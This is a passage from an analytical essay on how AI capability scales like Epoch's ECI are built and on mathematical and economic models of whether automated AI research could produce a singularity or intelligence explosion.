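Some evidence suggests that the scale is more than an arbitrary choice. The fit uses no release dates or compute figures, yet the best models' scores fall close to a straight line over time. They also rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Ho and colleagues found that their capability scores accounted for 85 percent of the variation in the logarithm of METR's horizon. Such simple relationships would be surprising if the spacing were badly distorted. But each of these quantities is a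 logarithm, or close to one. If we undid the logarithms, the measures would agree just as well, and all of them would show exponential progress.

The idea of equal impressiveness has been tested once, informally. Ho and colleagues found a gain of about 0.6 units on their original scale from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 1.0 from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but many people were less impressed by the second gain. They suggest that the many releases in between made GPT-5 feel like a smaller step, and that their estimates for early models are unreliable. Either explanation could be true, but both would make impressiveness a poor check on the scale.

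The checks on benchmark choice are better. The estimated pace was 0.55 units a year with all benchmarks included. When Ho and colleagues removed random groups of benchmarks 100 times, 95 percent of the estimates fell between 0.43 and 0.64. They also compared benchmarks on which AI companies do and don't publish results. Models scored only 0.12 units higher on the first group, which is about two months of progress and could easily be chance. Neither check addresses the essay's point about 2024, because removing benchmarks at random leaves the mix of old and new about the same, and the comparison used only benchmarks from 2024 onwards.

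The agreement among Epoch's measures is also weaker support than it looks, because the measures aren't fully independent. In the April 2026 comparison, Epoch AI built its mathematics index with the same kind of logistic model as the ECI, and METR's time horizons have since become one of the ECI's 59 benchmarks. The WeirdML index also used a logistic model and showed no acceleration, so the method alone doesn't produce one. But the essay's explanation would also predict no acceleration for WeirdML, since it is a single benchmark with a shallow slope.

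Ho and colleagues also tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data. When the simulated progress was steady, the method still detected an acceleration 38 percent of the time on average. I think reasoning models did speed up progress, because they came from a known change in how companies train models and arrived at about the time of the apparent acceleration. It is harder to say how much of the doubling in pace is real. A fairer test would give models from before and after 2024 the same large set of tasks, with old and new kinds in fixed proportions.

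### Could AI get a scale like temperature?

Early thermometers had a similar problem. Mercury and alcohol don't expand in quite the same way, so thermometers that agreed at two fixed points could disagree in between. Thermodynamics eventually gave physicists a temperature scale that didn't depend on any particular liquid.

*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) attempts something like this for AI, with a ratio scale measured in bits. In the test, models continue sequences. An item's difficulty is the information needed to specify the pattern, given the visible part of the sequence, plus the logarithm of the number of steps a reference language model takes to carry it out. Each extra bit doubles the search needed to find the answer, and at zero bits there is nothing to find. Twelve models did worse as the number of bits rose, and their abilities on this scale correlated fairly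 well (0.76) with their ECI scores.

An item's difficulty no longer depends on which models take the test, though it does depend on the choice of reference model. The scale also covers only one kind of problem so far. Even a true zero doesn't determine the shape of progress. If a model's ability rose linearly, by 10 bits a year, the search needed for the hardest problems it could solve would grow exponentially, by a factor of 1,024 a year.

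### Choosing a scale for the question

Someone deciding whether to hand a job to an AI model needs to know its success rate on that kind of job, and equal gains on the ECI can change that rate by very different amounts. In data from Epoch AI, GPT-4o solved 6 percent of a practice set of competition mathematics problems in August 2024, with an ECI score of about 129. A month later o1-mini, at about 137, solved 47 percent. GPT-5, at about 150, solved 91 percent, so any further ECI gain could add at most 9 percentage points. How much those last percentage points matter depends on the job. An autopilot that lands safely 99 percent of the time is still too dangerous to use, but a system that made a major scientific discovery in even 1 percent of its attempts would be extremely valuable.

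Money has a true zero, so it makes sense to say that an AI company's revenue has doubled, and saying so requires no theory of intelligence. The sceptical essay prefers economic measures for this reason. But revenue also depends on prices, competition and how quickly customers change their habits, so it can double without any improvement in the models.

An intelligence explosion depends on how much faster research goes with AI than without it. That speedup is also measured on a ratio scale, since a team that does two years' work in one has doubled its speed. Nobody knows how ECI points convert into research speed, and the effect of a straight line on the ECI depends on that conversion. If every 14 points doubled the speed of research, steady gains on the ECI would make research exponentially faster. If every 14 points added the equivalent of a tenth of the original human team, the same gains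 would take ten years to double the speed of research.

Some recent models of AI-driven research avoid this conversion by tracking computational efficiency instead of intelligence, as Ord explains. A doubling then simply means that the same computers can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. But these models leave out any gain from the researchers becoming smarter.

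## Can gains of constant size produce a singularity?

A score that gains the same number of points every year eventually passes any fixed level, but it never becomes infinite. If it instead gains the same number of points with every new generation of AI models, it can become infinite, provided the generations get shorter fast enough.

### When does a feedback loop reach infinity?

Ord begins with a general equation for AI systems that help to improve AI:

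dA/dt = f(A)

In the equation dA/dt = f(A), A is a measure of capability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and f gives that speed at each level of A. If f is a constant, such as 10 points a year, better systems improve no faster than worse ones did, and A rises in a straight line.

To see whether A becomes infinite at a finite date, divide the climb into tiny steps and add up the time they take. A step of size dA takes dA/f(A), because time is distance divided by speed. The whole climb from the starting level A₀ therefore takes

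t* = ∫ 1/f(A) dA, from A₀ to infinity

If this total is finite, A has a mathematical singularity at t*. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero, or A stops rising. At a constant 10 points a year, every extra 10 points takes another year, so the total grows without limit and there is no singularity.

The table leaves out constant factors, and T is the date of the singularity.

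| Speed, f(A) | Growth of A over time | Singularity? |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | Straight line | No |
| √A | Like t² | No |
| A | Exponential | No |
| A log A | Double exponential | No |
| A^1.01 | Like 1/(T − t)^100 | Yes |
| A² | Like 1/(T − t) | Yes |
| e^A | Like −log(T − t) | Yes |

Economists usually assume that the speed is proportional to some power of A. The roboticist Hans Moravec (2003) worked out in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* that any power above 1 gives a singularity. That singularity may be a long way off. Suppose A starts growing at 10 percent a year. If the speed is proportional to A², the singularity comes after 10 years. With A^1.1 it takes 100 years, and with A^1.01 it takes 1,000.

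The A log A rule gives super-exponential growth without a singularity. Under this rule the logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A takes as long to go from 100 to 10,000 as from 10,000 to 100 million, and every later squaring takes the same time again. Reaching infinity would take infinitely many squarings, so A never gets there in finite time. Ord thinks the rule could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose with the logarithm of that number, because they learned a little from one another. Kurzweil preferred the rule to the higher powers because it avoids infinity, but Moravec found that squaring the logarithm is enough to bring the singularity back.

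Some economists reject any equation with a singularity, on the grounds that nobody can gain infinite knowledge in a finite time. Sandberg (2009) objects in *An overview of models of technological singularity* that a model doesn't have to hold forever. It could describe growth accurately for years before something it leaves out takes over.

### A straight line that turns upward

An earlier model of Moravec's starts from steady linear progress and ends in a singularity. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumes that each fixed addition to the world's knowledge, W, multiplies computer speed, V, by a fixed factor, so that V = e^W. While people do all the research at a steady pace, knowledge rises in a straight line and computer speed grows exponentially, much as it did under Moore's law. Then computers start to contribute in proportion to their speed:

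dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 in the equation is the human contribution. V stays tiny for a long time, so knowledge rises almost exactly linearly, but the equation still has a singularity. The table shows how fast knowledge grows as the singularity approaches, assuming human research alone would double computer speed every two years.

| Time left | Pace of research, compared with people alone |
|---|---|
| 20 years | 1.001 times |
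| 10 years | 1.03 times |
| 4 years | 1.3 times |
| 2 years | 2 times |
| 1 year | 3.4 times |
| 1 month | 35 times |

Ten years before the singularity, progress is only 3 percent faster than on the old straight line. That difference is too small to detect on any benchmark, given the usual scatter of models around Epoch's line. So even an excellent straight-line fit is weak evidence against a later singularity.

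Linear growth in knowledge isn't evidence for a singularity either. Moravec called the assumption that computer speed grows exponentially with knowledge (V = e^W) "surely too optimistic", because new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete instead of multiplying its effect. If speed were merely proportional to knowledge, the model would give exponential growth and no singularity. If speed rose with the square of knowledge, the model would again give a singularity. While people do nearly all the work, linear growth in knowledge is consistent with all three versions.

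### Gains per year and gains per generation

These equations treat feedback as continuous, so that any improvement in AI speeds up research immediately. In practice, a model can't help build its successor until developers have trained it. Ord compares this to the howl of a microphone near a loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel between them, so the volume rises in steps of that length. Those steps are too short to notice, but a step in AI development can last months.

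The generation time is how long one round of the loop takes, from one AI system to the improved successor it helps build. If it can't fall below some minimum, a singularity is impossible, however large the improvements are. With one-year generations, there are only five improvements in five years, and five finite improvements can't add up to infinity. Even the A² rule, which gives a singularity when feedback is continuous, then gives only double-exponential growth.

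Ord proves a theorem about when a singularity does occur. It requires both of the following, and nothing else:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
- The gains in A add up to infinity.

The proof has three cases. If the generation times have no finite total, only finitely many generations can finish before any given date, and their gains add up to a finite number. If the gains have a finite total, A can never exceed its starting level plus that total, even after infinitely many generations. If the generation times have a finite total and the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish before a certain date, and by then their gains have taken A past every finite number.

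Constant gains meet the second condition because 10 + 10 + 10 and so on has no limit, so whether they lead to a singularity depends entirely on the generation times. Larger gains don't change this. If each generation multiplied the score by a million but took a year, the score would still be finite in every year. Shrinking gains can be enough, but not if they shrink too fast. Gains of 10, 5, 2.5 and so on add up to only 20 points, however quickly they arrive.

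### Ten points per generation

Suppose a score starts at 100 and each generation adds 10 points. The table shows the score at the end of each year in three cases. In the first, every generation takes 12 months. In the second, the initial generation takes 12 months and each later one takes 80 percent as long as the one before. The third is the same, except that no generation can take less than a month.

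| Year | 12 months each | Each 80% as long | 80%, with a one-month floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 120 | 120 | 120 |
| 3 | 130 | 140 | 140 |
| 4 | 140 | 170 | 170 |
| 5 | 150 | infinite | 260 |
| 10 | 200 | no value | 860 |

With 12-month generations, the score rises in a straight line by 10 points a year. In the second column, the generations take 12 months, 9.6 months, 7.7 months and so on, which adds up to 12/(1 − 0.8) = 60 months. Infinitely many generations fit into those five years, so the score passes every finite number even though no generation gains more than 10 points.

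After two years, all three scores are the same. The only early sign of acceleration is that the second generation finished after 21.6 months instead of 24.

The 50th generation in the second column would last about nine minutes, which is hardly enough time to train and test a frontier model. Ord considers it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops are already short. An AI system can rewrite the software around it in seconds, but that changes only a small part of the system, and the gains would probably run out quickly if the model itself stayed the same. Improving pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines could take decades.

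With the one-month floor, the generations stop getting shorter after the twelfth, about 56 months from the start. From then on the score rises in a straight line again, but much more steeply, at 10 points a month or 120 a year. There is no singularity, but progress that once took a decade now takes ten months. Ord similarly argues that a tenfold speed-up could be dangerous even if the shape of the curve never changed.

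### How quickly must the generations shorten?

Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI research, worked on this problem in the 1980s. In Ord's simplified version of his model, AI systems do the research that doubles computer speed. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and the singularity arrives four years after the start.

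In the original version, *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the cost of computing halved every four years, and that it would halve every two years once the artificial research community was as large as the human one. Starting when machines equal to the whole computer science community cost $100 million, if people spent $10 million a year on artificial researchers, his equations reached infinity in about 11 years. Spending ten times as much shortened this to less than five years. Solomonoff warned that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down. He expected the artificial community to grow at least 100-fold in those 11 years, and noted that the cost of computing could keep falling only if people kept inventing new technologies, as they had with transistors and integrated circuits.

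A singularity doesn't require each generation to take half as long as the last, but a linear speed-up is too slow, as Moravec found. Suppose the first generation takes a year, the second is twice as fast, the third three times as fast, and so on. The total time in years is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on, which grows without limit, though so slowly that it takes 12,367 generations to pass ten years. If each generation still adds 10 points, the score grows roughly exponentially over time. A quadratic speed-up is enough, because 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 and so on adds up to about 1.64 years.

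A very small change in the pattern can determine whether there is a singularity. If the nth generation takes 1/n^1.01 years instead of 1/n, the total time is just over 100 years instead of infinite. Nobody could distinguish those two patterns from a few real generations, so Ord argues that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out a singularity unless we already know the form of the equation. Even a rising growth rate does not guarantee a singularity. If a measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next, 30 percent the next and so on, its growth would be super-exponential, but it would never reach infinity.

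Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times. The release dates in Epoch AI's data are a poor substitute, because rival companies set many of the records and a model that beats another company's model is not usually its successor. From September 2024 to October 2025, new record-setting models on the ECI came 65 days apart on average. From then until June 2026 they came 41 days apart, and the average gain stayed at about two points. That resembles constant gains with shortening generations, but after June the next record took about three months.

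### Does the scale change the answer?

The previous section's problem, that the same progress can look linear on one scale and exponential on another, matters much less here. If B is the logarithm of A and either one passes every finite number by some date, so does the other. Changing the scale also doesn't change the generation times.

If the 10 points gained per generation in the example are ECI points, each generation would quadruple METR's time horizon, by Epoch's rough conversion of 5 points per doubling. If every generation took 12 months, the ECI would rise linearly and the horizon exponentially, and both would always be finite. If the first generation took 12 months and each later one took 80 percent as long as the one before, both would become infinite in month 60.

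Whether AI progress is super-exponential can depend on the scale used to measure it. If A is a double exponential, for instance, log A is an ordinary exponential. But taking the logarithm doesn't change whether there is a singularity.

### Singularities in the measure alone

The answer can change if one of the scales used to measure progress has a maximum. Suppose an AI system gets 90 percent of its tasks right, and its success rate rises by one percentage point a year. It fails once in every 10 tasks at the start, once in 20 after five years and once in 100 after nine. After ten years it never fails, so the average number of tasks per failure is infinite. That average after t years is 100/(10 − t), which is a hyperbola, even though the success rate rose by the same amount each year.

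Ord calls this a coordinate singularity, a term from physics. Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole contained an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from his choice of coordinates. The infinity at the centre, however, remains when the coordinates change.

METR's time horizon could have a coordinate singularity too. An infinite horizon would mean a system could reliably complete the kinds of task in METR's set, however long they were. It might still be unable to learn continually or come up with original ideas, and another system might solve much harder problems with less compute. Ord also doubts that long horizons would push generation times towards zero, since they measure the length of the tasks a system can handle, not how fast it works.

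The same could be true of effective compute, which is compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency. A system with unlimited effective compute could solve a vast number of problems. But if today's training methods depend on answers that a computer can check, the system might still do poorly at work where nobody has a clear way to rate the results.

The ECI formula contains an infinity as well. Rearranged to give a model's capability from its score on one benchmark, it reads

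C = D + ln(score / (1 − score)) / α

A perfect score makes the logarithm infinite. Statisticians can avoid this by "clipping" the score, which means counting 100 percent as something slightly lower. On ARC-AGI, a perfect score would imply an ECI of 167 if it counted as 99 percent, and 178 if it counted as 99.9 percent. The real index combines many benchmarks, which reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. In November, Epoch adopted a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior assumptions about plausible values. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) explains that this gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. But *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* (Tim H, 2026) reports that the new scores depend noticeably on the clipping. A sudden jump at the top of the index could therefore come partly from models getting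 perfect scores on old benchmarks.

### Passing a fixed level

Sandberg calls the simplest route to a singularity in the threshold sense "linear takeover". In this model, human intelligence stays constant at X, machine intelligence at time t is a + bt, and machines overtake people when t = (X − a)/b.

Crossing human level could still feel sudden. Sandberg bases the model on an argument by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky that people hardly notice differences between levels of intelligence far below their own. If so, machines would seem to make little progress for a long time and then pass through the whole human range quickly. Vinge said that computers would be as smart as humans, but only briefly.

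The estimate of b from the ECI is 14 points a year. Epoch's projection ends on 1 January 2027, when its line reaches 170. If the next record comes then, Epoch expects it to fall between 166 and 176. The table continues the line for three more years. Claude Fable 5.2 is already above the line, so the third column starts from that model's score of 174 in November 2026 and adds 14 points a year. The last column gives the score that a model on Epoch's line should get on the programming benchmark WeirdML.

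| January | Epoch's line | Same pace from Fable 5.2 | WeirdML score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 170 | 176 | 88% |
| 2028 | 184 | 190 | 96% |
| 2029 | 198 | 204 | 98.5% |
| 2030 | 212 | 218 | 99.5% |

A score of 212 would mean that a model was far better than today's at the kind of work that benchmarks test. The scale has no maximum, according to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, but benchmarks are bad at separating models that get nearly everything right. The 14 points between 2029 and 2030 would raise the WeirdML score by only one percentage point, even though WeirdML tests a wider range of ability than most benchmarks. Epoch would need much harder benchmarks to measure models at that level, so the meaning of a score of 212 depends partly on tests that nobody has written yet.

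Converting the scores into hours of work doesn't help much. Claude Opus 4.6 has an ECI of 155 and a time horizon of about 12 hours. If the horizon doubles every 5 points, a score of 212 would mean a horizon of about 16 years of full-time work. But from o3 to Opus 4.6 the horizon doubled about every 3 points, and at that rate a score of 212 would mean more than 3,000 years. Because METR changed its tasks, the second figure is no more reliable than the first.

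X is the bigger unknown, because nothing on the ECI scale marks a human level. If superintelligence were at 250, models would reach it in late 2032 on Epoch's line. If it were at 400, they would reach it in 2043, or in about 2065 at the older models' rate of 6 points a year. Nobody knows which level is closer to the truth, or whether the benchmarks could detect superintelligence at all.

The two current models at the top of the index fell short of Epoch's standard for an employee in Hong's tests, so that threshold is probably above 174, if it corresponds to an ECI score at all. AI may also reach it at different times for different kinds of work. GPT-6 Astra's scores for mathematics and software engineering were 6 points apart, or about five months of progress on Epoch's line. Lee found that it beat Claude Fable 5.1 overall but was 3 points behind it in software engineering. The gap could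 be far larger for work that is hard to check automatically.

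## What happens when AI does the work of AI research?

The research that makes AI better matters more to the course of AI progress than any other kind of work. While people do this research, its pace depends on how many researchers companies can hire and how much compute they can buy. If AI systems take it over, every improvement in AI also enlarges or improves the research staff. Moravec included this feedback in his equations but assumed its strength. Researchers have since tried to measure it, and many of their estimates are so close to the line between acceleration and slowdown that nobody can yet say which would happen.

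### Chalmers's argument

Good described his chain of self-designing machines in a few sentences. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the idea into premises, so that anyone who disagrees has to say which one fails. Chalmers, a philosopher, uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human and "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human. "AI++" is superintelligence, at least as far above the cleverest human as that person is above a mouse. The argument has three premises:

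1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

"Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Each premise also makes an exception for "defeaters", anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a war, a ban or a lack of interest.

Chalmers gives two main reasons for the first premise. The brain seems to be a machine, so people should eventually be able to emulate it. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster.

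The second premise depends on how people build the first AI. Refining some methods doesn't produce a smarter AI. For example, a perfect copy of a brain is only as clever as the original. Chalmers thinks machine learning is different, because developers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Developers have improved today's frontier models, which come from machine learning, in both ways many times, so this premise looks stronger now than it did in 2010.

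The third premise combines Good's argument with an assumption that Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. Under this thesis, a machine that is more intelligent than its designer can always design another that surpasses it by at least the same proportion. If every machine is 10 percent more intelligent than its designer, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the people who designed the first. But if the gains start at 10 percent and halve with each generation, the total gain is only about 21 percent, however many generations there are.

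Chalmers considers diminishing returns of this kind perhaps the most serious structural objection, but still finds the thesis plausible. He argues that small differences between human designers seem to have large effects, giving the example that Alan Turing could design a computer while an average person could design nothing of importance. This evidence is thin because Turing also had a mathematician's training and colleagues, so the comparison mixes ability with circumstances. It also covers only one step, and the argument needs dozens. Chalmers concedes that the argument can succeed on one scale of intelligence and fail on another, such as its logarithm. Without an agreed scale, nobody can check whether 10 percent more intelligence leads to another 10 percent.

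The argument doesn't strictly need general intelligence. Chalmers notes that it works for any ability if having more of it makes a system better at creating systems with that ability, and he suggests programming as an example. The chain could even start with a system well below human level overall.

### The standard model

Economists avoid the missing scale by tracking efficiency, the amount of AI work that a given amount of compute can do, and asking how quickly research raises it. Ord traces the usual equation to a theory of economic growth that Charles Jones published in 1995:

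dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1 − β)

A is efficiency, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each researcher is. The other two letters stand for two kinds of diminishing returns to research.

The first, λ, accounts for duplicated effort. It is at most 1, and it is lower when researchers waste more time on coordination or on ideas that others are already testing. With λ = 0.6, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.5 times as fast.

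The second, β, accounts for ideas getting harder to find, since researchers usually pick the easy ones first. With β = 0.5, the percentage growth rate that a team of constant size can achieve drops by 29 percent every time efficiency doubles, so companies have to keep hiring to maintain the pace.

Now suppose that AI systems can do everything the researchers do. Research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the compute available for running those systems. Substituting this into the equation gives

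dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

and dividing by A gives the percentage growth rate:

(dA/dt) / A = δ C^λ A^(λ − β)

If the amount of compute is fixed, only the last factor can change. When λ is larger than β, the extra researchers more than make up for the harder ideas, and growth accelerates. When λ is smaller, growth slows down, and when the two are equal, it is exponential. The condition for acceleration is usually written as

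r = λ/β > 1

where r is the returns to research, or the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. (Ord uses the letter r for a different quantity, the whole power of A, which is 1 + λ − β. Both versions of r pass 1 at the same point, but they are otherwise different numbers.)

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, r is 1.2 here and 1.1 in Ord's notation. Swapping the two values lowers r from 1.2 to 0.83. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first one takes six months.

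| Doubling | λ = 0.6, β = 0.5 | λ = 0.5, β = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 months | 6.0 months |
| 2nd | 5.6 | 6.4 |
| 3rd | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| 5th | 4.5 | 7.9 |
| 10th | 3.2 | 11.2 |
| 20th | 1.6 | 22.4 |

In the first case, each doubling takes 93 percent as long as the one before, and infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years. In the second, each doubling takes 7 percent longer than the one before. Twenty doublings, which make AI a million times as efficient, take 5.6 years in the first case and almost 21 in the second. However, each of the first three doublings differs by only a few weeks between the two cases.

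r determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. With no duplicated effort (λ = 1) and β = 0.83, r would still be 1.2, but the singularity would come after 4.6 years instead of seven and a half. Both dates depend on instant feedback. By Ord's theorem, a minimum generation time would rule out the singularity itself, though not a long acceleration beforehand.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before AI research is automated. If research labour and efficiency both grow at steady percentage rates, new ideas must be getting harder to find at a rate that offsets the extra researchers, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives a rough example for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm became 28 percent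 more efficient per year on large problems, while measures of the US programming workforce grew by about 7 percent a year, so r was about 4.

Most of the other estimates Eth and Davidson collected come from more careful statistical work by Epoch AI, which measured research input by the number of researchers in each field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming (a kind of optimisation) | 1.1 |
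| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (amount of data needed) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic puzzles | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Eth and Davidson consider image recognition the most relevant field in the table. Its 90 percent range runs from 0.8 to 2.4, so the data fit either a slowdown or a strong acceleration. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later estimated 1.89 for language models, with a range of 1.07 to 3.21, according to a comparison in Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026).

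Eth and Davidson then adjusted the figures by judgement. They thought r might double because better training methods combine with better ways of using a finished model, and might double again because research also gives models new abilities, which measures of efficiency partly miss. Their best guess was therefore 1 to 4. But past researchers had more compute for experiments every year, while in a software intelligence explosion AI would improve rapidly on a fixed stock of hardware. For that case they lowered the range to 0.5 to 2.

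The final range runs from half to twice the threshold, so it hardly favours either outcome. Eth and Davidson still call a software intelligence explosion "at least decently likely" if nobody tries to prevent it. That conclusion depends as much on the three adjustments as on the measured values.

Progress could be very fast even if r is below 1. Forethought expects that the compute used to train the first fully automated research system could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers. At first it might run the equivalent of only a few thousand, if the system needs thousands of seconds to match one second of human thought. Eth and Davidson guess that this extra labour would cut the doubling time of software efficiency from about six months to one or two months.

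Suppose the first doubling of efficiency takes a month and no effort is duplicated. With r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and efficiency still grows about 30-fold in under a year. With r = 3, they take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days, and infinitely many doublings would take less than three months in total. In the first case, each doubling takes longer than the last, but Eth and Davidson point out that over that first year AI might still improve roughly as fast as it does today with growing budgets and better chips.

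### Experiments need compute as well as labour

Most AI research is experimental. Someone proposes a change to the training method, trains a model with it and compares that model with one trained the old way. AI systems could propose millions of changes, but without more chips, most would have to wait to be tested. This is the main objection to a software intelligence explosion.

The strength of the objection depends on how well labour can replace compute. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1 percent more expensive relative to compute, companies will use σ percent more compute per researcher. A common formula for research effort is

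F = [γ K^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − γ) L^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where K is compute for experiments, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. The table shows how much total research effort grows when labour increases and compute doesn't, if both inputs have equal weight.

| Increase in labour | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 1 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
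| 1 million times | 1 | 2.0 | 1,000 | 250,500 |

With σ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers can at most double research effort. With σ at 2, they increase it 250,000-fold.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out when growth becomes explosive in each case. If σ is above 1, λ has to exceed β, as before. If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labour's weight, so (1 − γ)λ has to exceed β. With equal weights, the earlier accelerating example would slow down, because (1 − γ)λ would be 0.3, which is less than the β of 0.5. If σ is below 1, there is no explosion unless ideas get easier to find as research advances. Whitfill and Wu find that fairly implausible, because progress could then explode even with a fixed team of human researchers.

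Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of the AI companies OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages in that period, and the companies used much more of it per employee. From the size of that response, they got σ = 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute.

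Frontier models have grown so much that an experiment at close to full scale takes far more compute than it used to. A second version of the estimate therefore replaces raw compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute used for training, times a constant for how well researchers can extrapolate from smaller tests. This version gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

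Whitfill and Wu also repeated both calculations with parts of the data removed or changed.

| Data used | σ with raw compute | σ with frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

They describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the 0.89 in the last row is below 1, though only by about one standard error. So the first version doesn't reliably support an explosion either.

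A bigger problem with the second version is that companies don't publish how much compute they use for research. Whitfill and Wu relied on a single press report that put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its spending on training compute, and they applied that fraction to every company in every year. This makes the number of frontier experiments constant by assumption, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong" as a result. Because research compute is set at a third of training compute, once the estimate controls for training compute, prices can explain only changes in staff numbers. The near-zero σ is therefore weak evidence about whether careful thought can replace large experiments.

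Eth and Davidson had suggested several ways around a shortage of compute. With more efficient algorithms, each experiment needs less compute, so the same chips can run more of them. Researchers can also learn from small models, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. AI systems doing the research could find bugs before an experiment starts, stop it once the answer is clear and analyse the results more thoroughly.

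The first suggestion works only if experiments stay the same size. If companies also use the better algorithms to make their best model stronger, an experiment near the frontier takes as much compute as before, and Whitfill and Wu note that the number of such experiments doesn't rise. The second has a similar limit, because learning to extrapolate from experiments at a thousandth of full scale is a one-off gain. To escape the bottleneck that way, researchers would have to go on to learn from experiments at a ten-thousandth of full scale, then a millionth. Nobody has shown how small experiments can be and still predict full-scale results, and a good answer would settle more of this dispute than better wage data would.

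### Work that has to happen in order

Some research takes time no matter how many chips and researchers are available. In the standard model, λ is constant, so doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same percentage whether there are a hundred or a hundred billion of them. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, finds this implausible. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements, probably in several rounds.

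Trammell proposes that tools for dividing and coordinating research limit how many researchers can be useful at once, and that knowing r alone isn't enough to predict whether there will be an explosion. If these tools improve at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard result holds. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology itself improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If they improve only fast enough for exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it accelerate. In all three cases, an r below 1 rules out a software explosion.

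Artificial researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, because new copies can start with everything the others know. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Trammell suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, to see when extra agents stop helping. Hardly anyone has studied this.

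The most obvious time-consuming step is training, which can take months for a frontier model. Eth and Davidson argue that companies could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten it. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a two-month training run could take a third as long and still leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. They therefore expect training time to delay an explosion but not prevent it. That holds only if training keeps getting shorter in every generation, and a company in a race might prefer to use the whole gain to build a stronger model.

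### Efficiency and capability

In the standard model, enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. Tadepalli points out that, by this logic, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His own model therefore separates progress in capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, from progress in efficiency, the amount of work it does on those tasks per unit of compute.

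Neither is enough alone. Suppose AI can do a share α of the tasks and people have to do the rest. However much AI labour there is, research output can't exceed

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

where L is now the number of human researchers, and σ is how easily one research task can replace another. At Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61, the limit is about 6 times what people could do alone when AI can do half the tasks, and about 370 times when it can do 90 percent. Raising efficiency without capability eventually runs into this limit. Raising capability without efficiency fails for a different reason, since the same fixed amount of AI labour has to cover more and more tasks.

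An explosion therefore needs returns above 1 for both efficiency and capability. The efficiency calculation is the same as before. Tadepalli estimates that AI becomes about 2.5 times as efficient every year, while research staff at frontier companies grows by a factor of about 2.4, which gives efficiency returns of 1.07. The estimated capability returns are much higher, at 3.45.

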